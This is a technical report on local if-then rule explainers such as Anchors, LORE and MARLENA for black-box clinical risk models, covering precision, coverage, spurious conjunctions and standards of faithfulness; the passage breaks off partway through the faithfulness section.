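# Local rule explanations of black-box clinical risk classifiers: faithfulness, spurious conjunctions and instability

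## What does a local rule say about a patient's predicted risk?

A local rule explanation is a short if-then statement that a separate program, the explainer, generates for a single prediction of a machine-learning model. In medicine the prediction is usually a risk. For example, when a model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the explainer might give the reason "age over 65 and raised lactate, therefore high risk". (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) Most problems with these explanations arise because a rule can match the model's predictions without describing how the model made them. The patient may be over 65 with raised lactate, and the model may flag nearly all such patients, but it may have based its prediction on something else.

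### Risk classifiers in hospitals

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that an outcome is present now or will occur later. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SCORE-2, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol values. A risk classifier then applies a cutoff to turn the probability into a label. With a cutoff of 30%, a patient at 31% and a patient at 90% are both labelled "high risk", and an explanation of the label alone does not distinguish them.

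According to a data brief from ASTP (2025), the office of the US Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, 71% of the non-federal acute care hospitals that answered its survey questions had predictive AI in or attached to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals with such models use them to predict the course of inpatients, and 87% use them to identify high-risk outpatients. Not all of these models are black boxes, meaning models whose computation is hidden or too complex for a person to follow. The brief's definition of predictive AI includes statistical analysis as well as machine learning, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes*.

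Hospitals use models that nobody can read partly because those models are more accurate, or because people hope they are. Carriero and colleagues note that proponents expect complex models fed with more kinds of data to give better and more personal estimates. Such models quickly become too complex to read. Gradient boosting, a popular technique, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and a person who can follow any one tree can hardly follow the sum of 400. Procurement is probably another reason. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% of hospitals have models from their records vendor, and a hospital that gets its model with its record system may never see how the model works, even if it is simple.

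### A rule beside a list of weights

Explainers are meant to make up for this, and many of them give each feature a numerical weight. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple linear model to the black box near one case and reports the coefficients. SHAP, also widely used, divides the prediction among the features. For a flagged patient, the weights might be +0.31 for raised lactate, +0.12 for age, +0.10 for fast breathing and +0.01 for diabetes. A rule explainer would print only "raised lactate and age 65 or over, therefore high risk", with no number for any feature. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this contrast as one between a local linear model and a local rule.

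The case for rules is that they show where an explanation applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. A list of weights gives some idea why the model put one man below that line, but not whether the same weights hold for his neighbour. With the rule "education no higher than high school", a reader can tell whether the explanation covers the neighbour by checking the neighbour's education. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced the best-known rule explainer, also called Anchors, has a neater example from film reviews. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" has a positive weight, and a reader who applied that weight to "not good" would get the model's behaviour backwards. The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" avoids this mistake because it doesn't cover "not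 good".

Rules from real clinical models are more complicated. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts the risk of arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. An algorithm extracted the model's 301 rules from a group of neural networks. The rules join numeric conditions with "and", and several can apply to one patient. The team thought doctors and patients might not fully understand the raw rules, so it converted them into a ranking of factors, with body mass index at the top.

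### Conditions, precision and coverage

A condition is a test on one feature, such as "age 65 or over". Computer scientists also call it a predicate or a literal. Conditions joined by "and" form a conjunction. A local rule is a conjunction that the patient satisfies, offered as the explanation of the patient's label.

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, makes the remaining terms concrete. It has four yes-or-no features: raised lactate, age 65 or over, fast breathing and diabetes. It flags a patient as high risk if

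lactate is raised AND (the patient is 65 or over OR is breathing fast).

The data include diabetes, but the model does not use it. The patient whose label we want to explain has all four features, so the model flags her.

Suppose the ward has 200 patients, 50 of whom have raised lactate. The model flags 44 of those 50, and the six it doesn't flag are under 65 and breathing normally. Four rules that our patient satisfies perform as follows.

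| Rule for "high risk" | Patients who satisfy it | Of these, flagged by the model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 50 | 44 | 88% | 25% |
| Raised lactate and 65 or over | 32 | 32 | 100% | 16% |
| Raised lactate and 65 or over and diabetes | 15 | 15 | 100% | 7.5% |
| Raised lactate and diabetes | 20 | 19 | 95% | 10% |

Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule to which the model gives the explained patient's label. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. In symbols, with *f* for the model, *x* for the patient, *A* for the rule and *z* for a case drawn at random:

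precision(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* )

coverage(*A*) = P( *z* satisfies *A* )

Both depend on the sampling distribution, which is the source of *z*. In the table, *z* comes from the 200 patients on the ward. An explainer may use real records or artificial cases created by altering the patient's own values, and the same rule can score differently on each.

A rule that lists every one of the patient's values covers only cases identical to hers, so it has perfect precision but is useless as an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a set precision, 95% in their examples. The resulting rule can still be too specific to explain much. For one man whose predicted chance of a high income was 0.57, just above the classification threshold, their method returned a rule with nine of a possible twelve conditions.

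Precision measures how often the rule agrees with the model, regardless of the patients' outcomes. It stays at 100% whether ten of the 32 patients on the ward who are 65 or over with raised lactate go on to deteriorate or none do.

### Three claims in one sentence

A clinician who reads "raised lactate and age 65 or over, therefore high risk" beside a patient's name can take it to mean any of three things:

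1. The patient satisfies the rule.
2. The model gives nearly all patients who satisfy the rule the same label.
3. The model used these conditions to arrive at the label.

We can check the first claim against the patient's chart. To check the second, we need a supply of cases and the model's outputs for them, but not access to the model's internals. The third claim is about the model's computation and does not follow from the other two. For example, "raised lactate and diabetes" is true of our patient and has 95% precision on the ward, enough to pass the usual threshold, but the model does not use diabetes. The rule's precision is high because all but one of the diabetic patients with raised lactate also happen to be old or breathing fast.

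Most published tests of rule explainers don't go beyond the second claim. *ReasonX* (2026) compares its tool's rules with those of Anchors on precision, coverage and length, over 100 test cases. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) also reports precision and coverage. The lymphedema rules of Umbrico and colleagues came from an algorithm that maximises what they call fidelity. They calculate it as the number of cases on which rule and model agree, divided by the number that satisfy the rule. This is precision, so it doesn't test the third claim, despite the name.

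A rule can predict a black box's output well without describing what the black box computes. ReasonX takes its rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the black box, so their conditions are, strictly, those of a different model. In the ReasonX comparison, these rules still had higher precision and coverage than those of Anchors. Such scores are good evidence that a rule predicts the black box, but they should not be read as evidence about what it computes. Similarly, *Nothing Else Matters* reports that, on hospital readmission data, two rules described the behaviour of a 400-tree model over 81% of the input space with high precision, which does not mean that the 400 trees consist mostly of two rules.

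Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced Anchors, also fail to separate these claims. They call their rules faithful "by construction", but the construction ensures only that a rule predicts the model's labels, with high probability and on the chosen sampling distribution. One of their models predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, and one of the rules explaining it has the conditions male, black, one to five prior offences, not married, and crime not against property. From rules like this they conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions, "as race and gender feature prominently". The conclusion may well be correct, but it requires evidence that the model's predictions depend on race and gender, and they had measured only how well the rules predict the model's labels.

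Testing the third claim requires knowing the right answer beforehand, which a black box does not reveal, so researchers can generate the data themselves. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) uses data in which two features and the sign of a third determine the label, and another 99 features are noise. A random forest (a model that takes a vote among many decision trees) learned the task almost perfectly, and the paper compares the rules that Anchors gave for it with those from the paper's own method. Anchors tended to give much longer rules, as one would expect if they included noise features. The known answer describes the data rather than the forest, so the test assumes that the forest learned the true pattern and not an accidental substitute. The forest's near-perfect accuracy makes this assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

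Even when we can see a model's formula, it can be unclear which features the model used for a given patient. Our patient is over 65 and breathing fast, but the model would still flag her if she were 40, because of her breathing. The rules "raised lactate and 65 or over" and "raised lactate and fast breathing" both guarantee the label, and nothing in the formula favours one over the other. We have to define what faithfulness should require in such a case, and precision can't settle that for us. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), for instance, counts a rule's precision as one measure of faithfulness, called local sufficiency, and the two rules tie on that measure.

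### Spurious conjunctions

This report calls the rule about lactate and diabetes a spurious conjunction, meaning a rule that passes the explainer's test even though it includes a condition that does not affect the model's output or omits one that does. This is a working definition, because the literature does not seem to have a settled name for this kind of failure.

In the table, "raised lactate and 65 or over and diabetes" is spurious because it includes diabetes, which is an extra condition. "Raised lactate and diabetes" also includes it, and omits what the model requires besides lactate. "Raised lactate" alone fails a 95% test, but an explainer set to 85% would accept it, and the rule would then be spurious by omission. An omission makes a rule spurious only if the label can still vary when the rule's conditions hold. Leaving fast breathing out of "raised lactate and 65 or over" does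 not make that rule spurious, because breathing cannot change the label once those two conditions hold.

The nearest existing term is "spurious rule", from data mining. In *A Bayesian Scoring Technique for Mining Predictive and Non-Spurious Rules*, Batal, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2022) call a rule spurious if it adds irrelevant items to a simpler rule that already predicts the outcome. Their example has 150 people, 50 of whom have coronary heart disease. Of the 50 people with a family history of the disease, 60% have it. Of the 32 who have a family history and are white, 65.6% do. Nearly all of the longer rule's strength comes from family history, even though the rule passes a standard significance test with a *p*-value of about 0.00001. In a direct comparison with the shorter rule, the probability that being white added anything was 0.47.

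Batal and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten features, only one of which was related to the outcome. Of the 1,257 feature combinations common enough to consider, 284 passed the significance test, and 245 still passed after a correction for multiple testing. A filter that keeps a rule only if it beats all of its own simplifications let through 451. Only one of these rules was useful. This result partly applies to explainers, since a test that evaluates a rule on its own will tend to also pass versions with irrelevant conditions added. But Batal and colleagues were studying which features predict an outcome such as heart disease, whereas an explainer has to identify what changes the model's prediction.

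Other related terms also concern superfluous conditions. *Specious rules* (2017) treats a rule as redundant when a more general one accounts for it. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls a literal redundant when removing it leaves the whole rule set equivalent to the original. One of its example rules requires both a salary and an age over 10, under the assumption that only adults have salaries.

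In *Relevance-Aware Rule*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) study irrelevant conditions in decision trees, where every rule inherits all the tests on the path from the root, including unnecessary ones. They caution that a condition can be unnecessary for the label and still separate groups with different probabilities, which matters for risk models. Suppose the invented model computed a probability and applied a 30% cutoff, and diabetes raised that probability from 60% to 80%. Diabetes would be redundant for the label but relevant to the risk. None of these terms covers the missing condition, so the working definition is wider.

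"Spurious" also has an older, easily confused meaning in statistics, where a spurious relationship is a non-causal one that arises from coincidence or confounding (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). Models often learn such relationships. Carriero and colleagues simulated 20,000 patients in whom diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. When they trained a model on these patients with diabetes left out of the data, insulin became its strongest predictor of kidney disease. Insulin does not cause kidney disease, and taking patients off it would likely harm them. The rule "on insulin, therefore high risk" would be medically absurd, but it could still describe the model accurately and show that its predictions depend on a non-causal relationship.

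With a spurious conjunction, the fault is in the explanation. The rule "raised lactate and diabetes" is inaccurate because the model never uses diabetes. A team that believed the rule might waste effort retraining the model to remove a dependence it doesn't have. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* that bugs found in an unfaithful explanation may be artifacts of the explanation. Medical plausibility doesn't help tell the two cases apart, since the accurate rule about insulin looks wrong to a doctor and the inaccurate one about diabetes looks sensible.

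## How do the main algorithms find a rule for one patient?

Most rule explainers use only the model's inputs and outputs. They feed it cases, collect its labels, and look for a conjunction that the patient satisfies and most cases with the other label don't. They differ mainly in where the cases come from, and two explainers can give quite different reasons for the same prediction. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, compared their explainer, LORE, with Anchors on a German credit dataset. For one loan applicant, LORE gave four conditions: a loan of more than 836, home ownership, no other debtors, and a credit history in the category "critical account". Anchors gave only the same credit history and a loan term of at most 18 months.

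### Anchors: turning a record into conditions

Anchors begins by listing the conditions that the patient satisfies. A yes-or-no feature such as diabetes supplies one condition. A numeric feature such as lactate level must first be divided into bins, and the user or the software sets the boundaries. The version of Anchors in Alibi, Seldon's open-source package, cuts each numeric feature at its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by default.

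Suppose these percentiles on some ward are 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 mmol/L, and a patient's lactate is 3.0. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the package can then offer exactly three conditions on lactate: above 1.1, above 1.6 and above 2.4. These thresholds come from the spread of values in the training data, so they may not match the thresholds that doctors use or those at which the model's prediction changes. The Alan Turing Institute lists this as a limitation of Anchors, noting that binning can lose information and create arbitrary thresholds.

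Binning can also leave the search without a valid rule. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the explained case exactly is always valid, so the search must eventually find one, but this holds only when the rule uses exact values. Suppose the model's answer changes at a lactate of 4.0 and the top bin includes both 3.0 and 5.0. Two patients with those values can get different labels even if they are alike in everything else, and no list of binned conditions will separate them. According to Alibi's guide to the algorithm, when no rule reaches the precision threshold, the package returns the one with the highest coverage among those that missed it. A clinician would need to see the rule's precision to know that it missed the threshold.

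### Growing the rule

Anchors starts from the empty rule, which every case satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. To test a candidate rule, it draws rows from a reference dataset, overwrites the features named in the rule with values that satisfy it, and runs the model to label the altered rows. It then calculates the rule's precision on these rows.

The invented ward from earlier shows how the search proceeds. The model there flags anyone with raised lactate who is also at least 65 or breathing fast. Suppose that 60 of the 150 patients with normal lactate are at least 65 or breathing fast. Including the 44 flagged patients, 104 people on the ward are then at least 65 or breathing fast.

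The empty rule has a precision of 22%, because the model flags 44 of the 200. In the first round Anchors tries each of our patient's four conditions alone:

- With lactate set to "raised" in every row, the model flags the 104 patients who are old or breathing fast, so precision is 52%.
- With age set to 65 or over, it flags the 50 with raised lactate, or 25%. Fast breathing gives the same figure.
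- With diabetes set to "yes", nothing changes, and precision stays at 22%.

The search selects raised lactate in the first round. In the second, adding either age or fast breathing raises precision to 100%, while adding diabetes leaves it at 52%. Two rules now meet the precision threshold, and Anchors should prefer the one with higher coverage. "Raised lactate and 65 or over" covers 16% of the ward. If "raised lactate and fast breathing" covers 13%, the search returns the rule that includes age.

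The algorithm has two published versions. In the 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest rule that passed, keeping only the best candidate at each step. Their 2018 version keeps several candidates at each step, a technique called beam search, and returns the passing rule with the highest coverage. It also discards any candidate whose coverage is below that of the best passing rule so far, since adding conditions can never increase coverage. Neither version checks every conjunction, and a patient with 20 yes-or-no features satisfies over a million of them, so the search may miss a better rule.

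### Deciding with few queries

The percentages above assume that we can run every altered row through the model. In practice, Anchors estimates them from samples, and sampling takes up most of its running time, according to *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). A few dozen samples are enough to see that diabetes at 22% is unlikely to beat lactate at 52%, so giving every candidate the same number would be wasteful.

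Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Each candidate rule is a machine, and one play consists of drawing an altered case and querying the model. The reward is one if the label matches the patient's and zero if it doesn't. Their method, KL-LUCB, keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate. At every step it samples from the candidate with the highest average so far and from whichever other candidate's range has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a tolerance *ε* above the leading candidate's lower limit.

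The leader still has to pass the threshold *τ*, usually 95%. If *τ* lies inside its range, Anchors goes on sampling until the whole range is on one side. The formal requirement is

P( precision(*A*) ≥ *τ* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is the accepted chance of error. Ribeiro and colleagues used *δ* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.1 and ten candidates at a time, and left the effect of these settings to future work. Alibi's defaults are looser. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed* reference page gives *δ* = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 and a single candidate. With only one candidate kept, a poor early choice is final. On the invented ward, coverage could no longer decide between age and fast breathing, so chance would, and a second run might well print the other rule.

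Another problem arises when one label is much more common than the other, as it is for most serious outcomes. If a model labels 97% of patients low risk, the empty rule already has 97% precision. An explainer with a 95% precision threshold can then justify a low-risk label with no conditions, which Alibi's guide describes as typical of very imbalanced data. Ribeiro and colleagues did not have this problem in their 2018 tests on tabular data because they trained their models on balanced versions of the datasets.

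Ribeiro and colleagues report that finding a rule takes seconds to minutes, while Yu and colleagues report that it can take hours in some settings. Yu and colleagues' faster version, MAnchors, stores low-precision rules from earlier inputs and adapts them to new ones. When explaining the language model Llama 3 (8B), it was 8.74 times faster and needed 87% fewer samples. If a hospital used MAnchors, the search for one patient's rule would sometimes start from a rule found for another patient, so the result might depend on which patients came earlier.

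### What happens to linked features

Many clinical features are correlated. Patients with raised lactate often have low blood pressure, for example, because circulatory failure can cause both. An explainer that changes one feature without the other creates combinations that are rare or impossible in real patients.

The 2018 paper describes the sampling only briefly. For tabular data, Anchors fixes the rule's conditions and draws new cases by "sampling the rest of the row as a whole". This preserves the relationships among features outside the rule, because their values all come from one real record. The Seldon code, a reimplementation that builds on the first author's own code, shows the rest of the procedure. It picks training rows at random, whether or not they satisfy the rule, then copies in the values of the rule's features from rows that do. If enough rows match, the copied values also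 come from a single record, which preserves the relationships among the rule's own features. If too few match, the code fills in some or all of those features separately. In every case, it loses the relationships between features inside the rule and features outside it. For example, if the rule requires only raised lactate, an altered patient gets the blood pressure of a random patient on the ward, not of a typical patient with raised lactate.

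The 2018 paper's notation suggests something different. Altered cases are drawn from *D*(*z*|*A*), which normally means the original distribution restricted to cases that satisfy *A*, and Yu and colleagues define it that way. The two readings give very different results on the invented ward, where "raised lactate and diabetes" has a precision of 95% among real patients but only 52% on altered cases, so Anchors would reject it. Cutting the link helps here because it shows that diabetes is irrelevant. However, the model then has to label combinations that may never have appeared in its training data, and its predictions for them may have little to do with how it classifies real patients.

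How much this matters probably depends on the data. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied their rules to real test records, using three kinds of model on each of three datasets (income, rearrest and loans). Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so the precision threshold mostly held on those records. None of the datasets was medical, and some individual rules could have done much worse than the average.

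### LORE: fitting a small tree nearby

LORE generates many artificial neighbours around the patient and uses the model to label them. It then fits a small decision tree to those labels and takes the rule from that tree, rather than building the rule one condition at a time.

The neighbours come from a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. LORE starts with identical copies of the patient. In each generation it keeps the fittest cases, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random draws. Half of the final neighbours should have the patient's label, and for these the fitness of a case *z* is

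fitness(*z*) = 1( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) ) + ( 1 − *d*(*x*, *z*) ) − 1( *z* = *x* )

Here 1(…) equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The first term rewards having the same label as the patient *x*. The second rewards closeness, with *d* a distance between 0 and 1, and the third penalises exact copies. For the other half, LORE reverses the first term to reward the opposite label. Guidotti and colleagues chose ten generations and 1,000 neighbours. Because the two halves have different labels and both stay close to the patient, they cluster around the boundary where the model's label changes, which gives the tree many cases for locating that boundary.

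When LORE draws a random value for a feature, it uses that feature's own distribution, independently of the other features. It can therefore break links between any two features, whereas Anchors keeps most of a real row intact. LORE prefers neighbours close to the patient, which limits how much they differ from the patient but doesn't make their combinations of values plausible.

The decision tree sets its own numeric thresholds, so LORE needs no bins. On the invented ward, the tree might split first on lactate and then on age, and use breathing only for patients under 65. Our patient's path would then give her the rule "if lactate is raised and age is 65 or over, high risk". If the tree split on breathing before age, her rule would name breathing instead of age.

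LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the label. It looks at every path in the tree that ends in the other label, counts how many of the path's conditions the patient fails, and keeps the paths with the fewest. In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan because he is 25 or under, is a clerk, and earns no more than 900. The decision would be reversed by a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job. Our patient would stop being high risk with one change, a normal lactate. She would also stop being high risk if she were under 65 and breathing normally, but LORE would leave that out because it takes two changes. A clinician who saw only the lactate counterfactual might think that only lactate mattered.

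LORE has parameters, including the number of neighbours, the rates of swapping and mutation, and the distance measure, but Guidotti and colleagues chose these themselves and describe the method as parameter-free, in contrast to Anchors with its precision threshold. Without such a threshold, LORE guarantees no minimum precision. Its rule agrees with the tree by construction, but the tree can disagree with the black box, even about the person whose prediction is being explained. In the paper's tests, the two agreed on that person in 94.2% of cases on a criminal-justice dataset and 92.5% on the credit data. In the remaining cases, the rule explained a label that the black box had not given. When Guidotti and colleagues made the changes suggested by the counterfactuals and queried the black box again, it agreed with the tree only 59% of the time on average, although the other ways of generating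 neighbours that they tried scored lower, between 35% and 50%.

### Rules consistent with past predictions

A third approach uses only real records instead of generating new cases. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, take a set of records and the labels the model gave them. They look for a rule that the patient satisfies and that no record with a different label satisfies, so the rule has 100% precision within that set.

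Finding the shortest such rule is a minimum set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover every item on a list with as few sets as possible. Here the items are the records with the other label, and each condition covers the records it excludes. On the invented ward, the model left 156 patients unflagged. "Raised lactate" excludes the 150 whose lactate is normal. The remaining six are all under 65 and breathing normally, so adding either "65 or over" or "fast breathing" excludes them and completes the rule.

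"Diabetes" excludes only five of the six, so "raised lactate and diabetes" fails because of one patient. If she had been on another ward, all 19 remaining patients with raised lactate and diabetes would have been flagged, and the rule would have counted as consistent. Unlike Anchors, this method keeps every real link between features, including accidental ones, which can look like general patterns when there are few records.

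Rudin and Shaposhnik applied the method to credit-risk models and found short rules within seconds. They also look for rules that many records satisfy, because a rule that fits only a few past customers is weak evidence about a new one. The resulting rule means that everyone in the records who satisfied the conditions got this label, which is easy to check but doesn't cover patients outside the records.

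### Several diagnoses at once

Anchors and LORE explain one label at a time, but some clinical models predict a list of diagnoses. In *Explaining Multi-Label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications*, Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues introduced MARLENA, which adapts LORE's approach to such models. MARLENA keeps the decision tree but changes how it finds neighbours.

MARLENA starts with a core of real people. One version picks people with features similar to the patient's and people for whom the model predicted similar diagnoses, in a ratio of seven to three. Another version combines both similarities in a single distance. The size of the core is half the square root of the number of available records, which is only about 33 people for a survey on women's health care with some 4,400 test records. MARLENA then draws 1,000 artificial neighbours based on the spread of each feature in the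 core.

One tree then predicts all the labels together, and the patient's path through it becomes a single rule. In the paper's illustration, an age between 60 and 70, a body mass index above 36.2, high blood sugar, raised insulin and high blood pressure lead to "diabetes, hypertension, hypothyroidism". The rule is compact, but a reader can't tell which condition goes with which diagnosis, such as whether blood sugar affected the prediction of hypothyroidism.

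Panigutti and colleagues measured how well the tree imitated the black box on artificial and real neighbours, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On the women's health survey, with a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) as the black box, the score was 0.92 on artificial neighbours but only 0.57 on real ones. They attributed the gap to how widely scattered the survey's real neighbours were, and left the details to future work. On the other two datasets, the scores for real neighbours were at least 0.81. The survey result is still a reason to test a rule on real cases as well as artificial ones.

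On the same survey, MARLENA's rules had about four conditions each, compared with 13 to 16 for rules from a single tree fitted to all the test records.

### Visit histories and medical codes

Panigutti (2022) describes Doctor XAI in *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* and later shows it to health professionals. The method explains models that take a patient's history as a sequence of visits. Each visit is a set of diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a classification that divides broad groups of diseases into more specific ones. Methods designed for tables have trouble with such data because two codes can be nearly synonymous and the order of visits can matter.

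Doctor XAI uses the classification to choose which codes to remove. In one example from the thesis, it picks 276.4, a mixed disorder of acid-base balance, at random from a patient's record, then deletes all the patient's codes in the parent group, 276, including 276.1 and 276.2. Deleting 276.4 alone might have little effect, since the two related codes could give the model much the same information. This is one of the few neighbourhood steps that deliberately account for links between features, using medical knowledge and not just the dataset's statistics.

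An ordinary decision tree takes one row per patient, so Doctor XAI needs a separate way to represent the order of visits. The black box first labels the altered histories in their original form. Doctor XAI then encodes each history as a single row, in which the number for a code reflects when that code appeared, and fits the tree to these rows. A decoding step translates the tree's numeric tests back into statements about visits. The final rule is therefore based on a summary of each history rather than the full sequence that the black box used.

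### When a test was never done

Clinical records have many missing values, which an explainer has to fill in. Guidotti and colleagues replace a missing number with the average and a missing category with the most common one. Panigutti and colleagues first drop any feature that is missing in more than 40% of records, then fill in the remaining missing values the same way.

If nobody measured a patient's lactate, the model receives the average, say 1.8, and the explainer may print "lactate below 2.4, therefore low risk". The rule describes the model's input correctly, but a clinician won't find a lactate result in the chart. The 40% limit can also remove features that matter for the sickest patients, because doctors order many tests only for patients they are worried about.

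Ribeiro and colleagues don't discuss missing values, so a hospital that uses Anchors has to decide how to handle them. It could treat "not measured" as a separate category, provided that the model does too. "Lactate not measured" could then appear as a condition in a rule. Such a rule could be informative, even if it might look odd, because doctors often skip a test when they see no need for it.

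The problem is subtler with codes and words. One of MARLENA's rules for clinical notes includes the condition "reflux = 0", which means that the word "reflux" does not occur in the note. This doesn't show that the patient has no reflux, because a note whose author never considered reflux would also satisfy the condition. A note with the phrase "no reflux" would fail it, because the note contains the word.

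The table below sets out what each method samples, what it guarantees and what it leaves to the user or to default settings.

| Method | Cases it uses | What it guarantees | What the settings decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Real rows, with the rule's features overwritten | Precision of at least *τ* on such cases, with confidence 1 − *δ*, if any binned rule can reach it | Bins, reference data, *τ*, *δ*, tolerance, number of candidates kept |
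| LORE | Artificial neighbours from a genetic algorithm, half with each label | Agreement with the fitted tree, but no minimum precision for the black box | Number of neighbours and generations, rates of swapping and mutation, distance measure |
| Globally consistent rules | Real records with the model's past labels | No record in the set satisfies the rule and has a different label | Which records to include, which conditions to allow, short rules or widely satisfied ones |
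| MARLENA | Artificial neighbours based on a small core of real people | Agreement with the fitted multi-label tree | Size of the core, balance between similar features and similar diagnoses, treatment of missing values |
| Doctor XAI | Visit histories with groups of related codes removed | Agreement with a tree fitted to encoded histories | Number of neighbours, method of altering them |

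## What would make a rule faithful to the model?

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers have defined several standards for it, and a rule can meet one but fail another. The weakest requires the rule to predict the model's label for most patients. Stricter ones require it to guarantee the label for every possible patient, to do so without unnecessary conditions, or to name the features the model used. The invented ward model is small enough that rules explaining it can be checked against each standard. It flags patients who have raised lactate and are either 65 or over or breathing fast, and it does not use diabetes.

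### Precision on a chosen set of patients

Earlier, "raised lactate" had a precision of 88% on the ward's records and 52% on the altered records that Anchors creates. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a third distribution, in which every combination of feature values is equally likely. Eight of the ward model's 16 possible inputs include raised lactate, and the model flags six of those eight, so the precision is 75%. All three figures are correct for the same model, so a precision figure means little unless we know which cases it comes from.

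The same holds when an explainer is used in a new place. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* gives the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations leave out marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but not in Australia. A hospital that adopts an explainer tested elsewhere should measure precision again on its own patients.

### Sufficiency and consistency

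The same paper divides faithfulness into two measures, sufficiency and consistency. A rule's sufficiency is simply its precision, so an explainer's average precision is its overall sufficiency. Consistency concerns a smaller group, the patients to whom the explainer gives the same conditions. With *e*(*x*) for the conditions it gives for patient *x*, and *f* and *z* as before,

consistency(*x*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*z*) = *e*(*x*) )

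The two measures can differ because many patients satisfy a rule without receiving it as their own explanation.

Suppose a model flags 44 patients on a ward, and an explainer gives "raised lactate" as the explanation for all of them. Six other patients have raised lactate but are not flagged, and their explanation is "under 65 and breathing normally". The explainer's consistency is 100%, because the model flags everyone whose explanation is "raised lactate". The sufficiency of "raised lactate" is only 88%, because the model flags 44 of the 50 patients who have it. A clinician who learned the rule from the explanations would never see an exception, but would wrongly expect the model to flag the other six patients when applying the rule to the whole ward.

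Consistency can also be lower than sufficiency. If the explainer gave "raised lactate" to the six unflagged patients and to only ten of the flagged ones, the sufficiency for those ten would still be 88%, but their consistency would fall to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. High average precision therefore doesn't guarantee high consistency, and the paper finds "no immediate relation" between the two for Anchors.

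The paper's census example shows the gap on real records. Anchors was run twice on the same man, with precision thresholds of 50% and 95%. At the 50% threshold, 2,364 people in the test data received the same rule as him, and the model gave them all the same label. But 7,438 people satisfied the rule, and 389 of them had the other label, so its sufficiency was 95%. The 95% threshold produced a longer rule with a sufficiency of 98%, but only 53 people received it.

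Very specific explanations are also hard to check. The paper proves that when every case gets its own explanation, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer that scores 100% on both measures from one that scores 50%. In a test on film reviews, an explainer that highlighted every word was perfect by definition, but its estimated scores were zero because no two reviews shared an explanation. A nine-condition rule can be hard to check in a hospital for the same reason, if no other patient satisfies it.

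### Sufficient for every possible patient

A stricter standard ignores how common each kind of patient is. A rule *A* is logically sufficient if

for every possible case *z*: if *z* satisfies *A*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

Izza and colleagues call the features in such a rule a weak abductive explanation. (Abduction is reasoning from a result back to a possible explanation.) "Raised lactate and 65 or over" meets this standard because the model flags all four possible inputs that satisfy it. "Raised lactate and diabetes" has 95% precision on the ward but fails the standard, because the model wouldn't flag a diabetic patient with raised lactate who was under 65 and breathing normally.

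Two logically sufficient rules for different labels also cannot both apply to one patient, because the model would have to give that patient both labels. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that rules checked only against a sample can conflict in this way. They imagine a mammal classifier where "feeds its young milk" explains why a mouse is classified as a mammal and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not, but a platypus satisfies both rules.

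Checking this standard takes a lot of computation, however. With a black box, the only general method is to try every combination of the features outside the rule, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Faster methods require access to the model's internals.

It is also unforgiving. Izza and colleagues describe a small decision tree with three features, in which a rule on two of them is logically sufficient. A rule on just one of those two covers 16 combinations, and the tree gives the explained label to 15. This rule fails because of a single exception, though its precision of 93.75% would pass a threshold of 93%. Since logically sufficient rules are often too long for people to use, Izza and colleagues study a relaxed version that requires only

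P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ) ≥ *δ*

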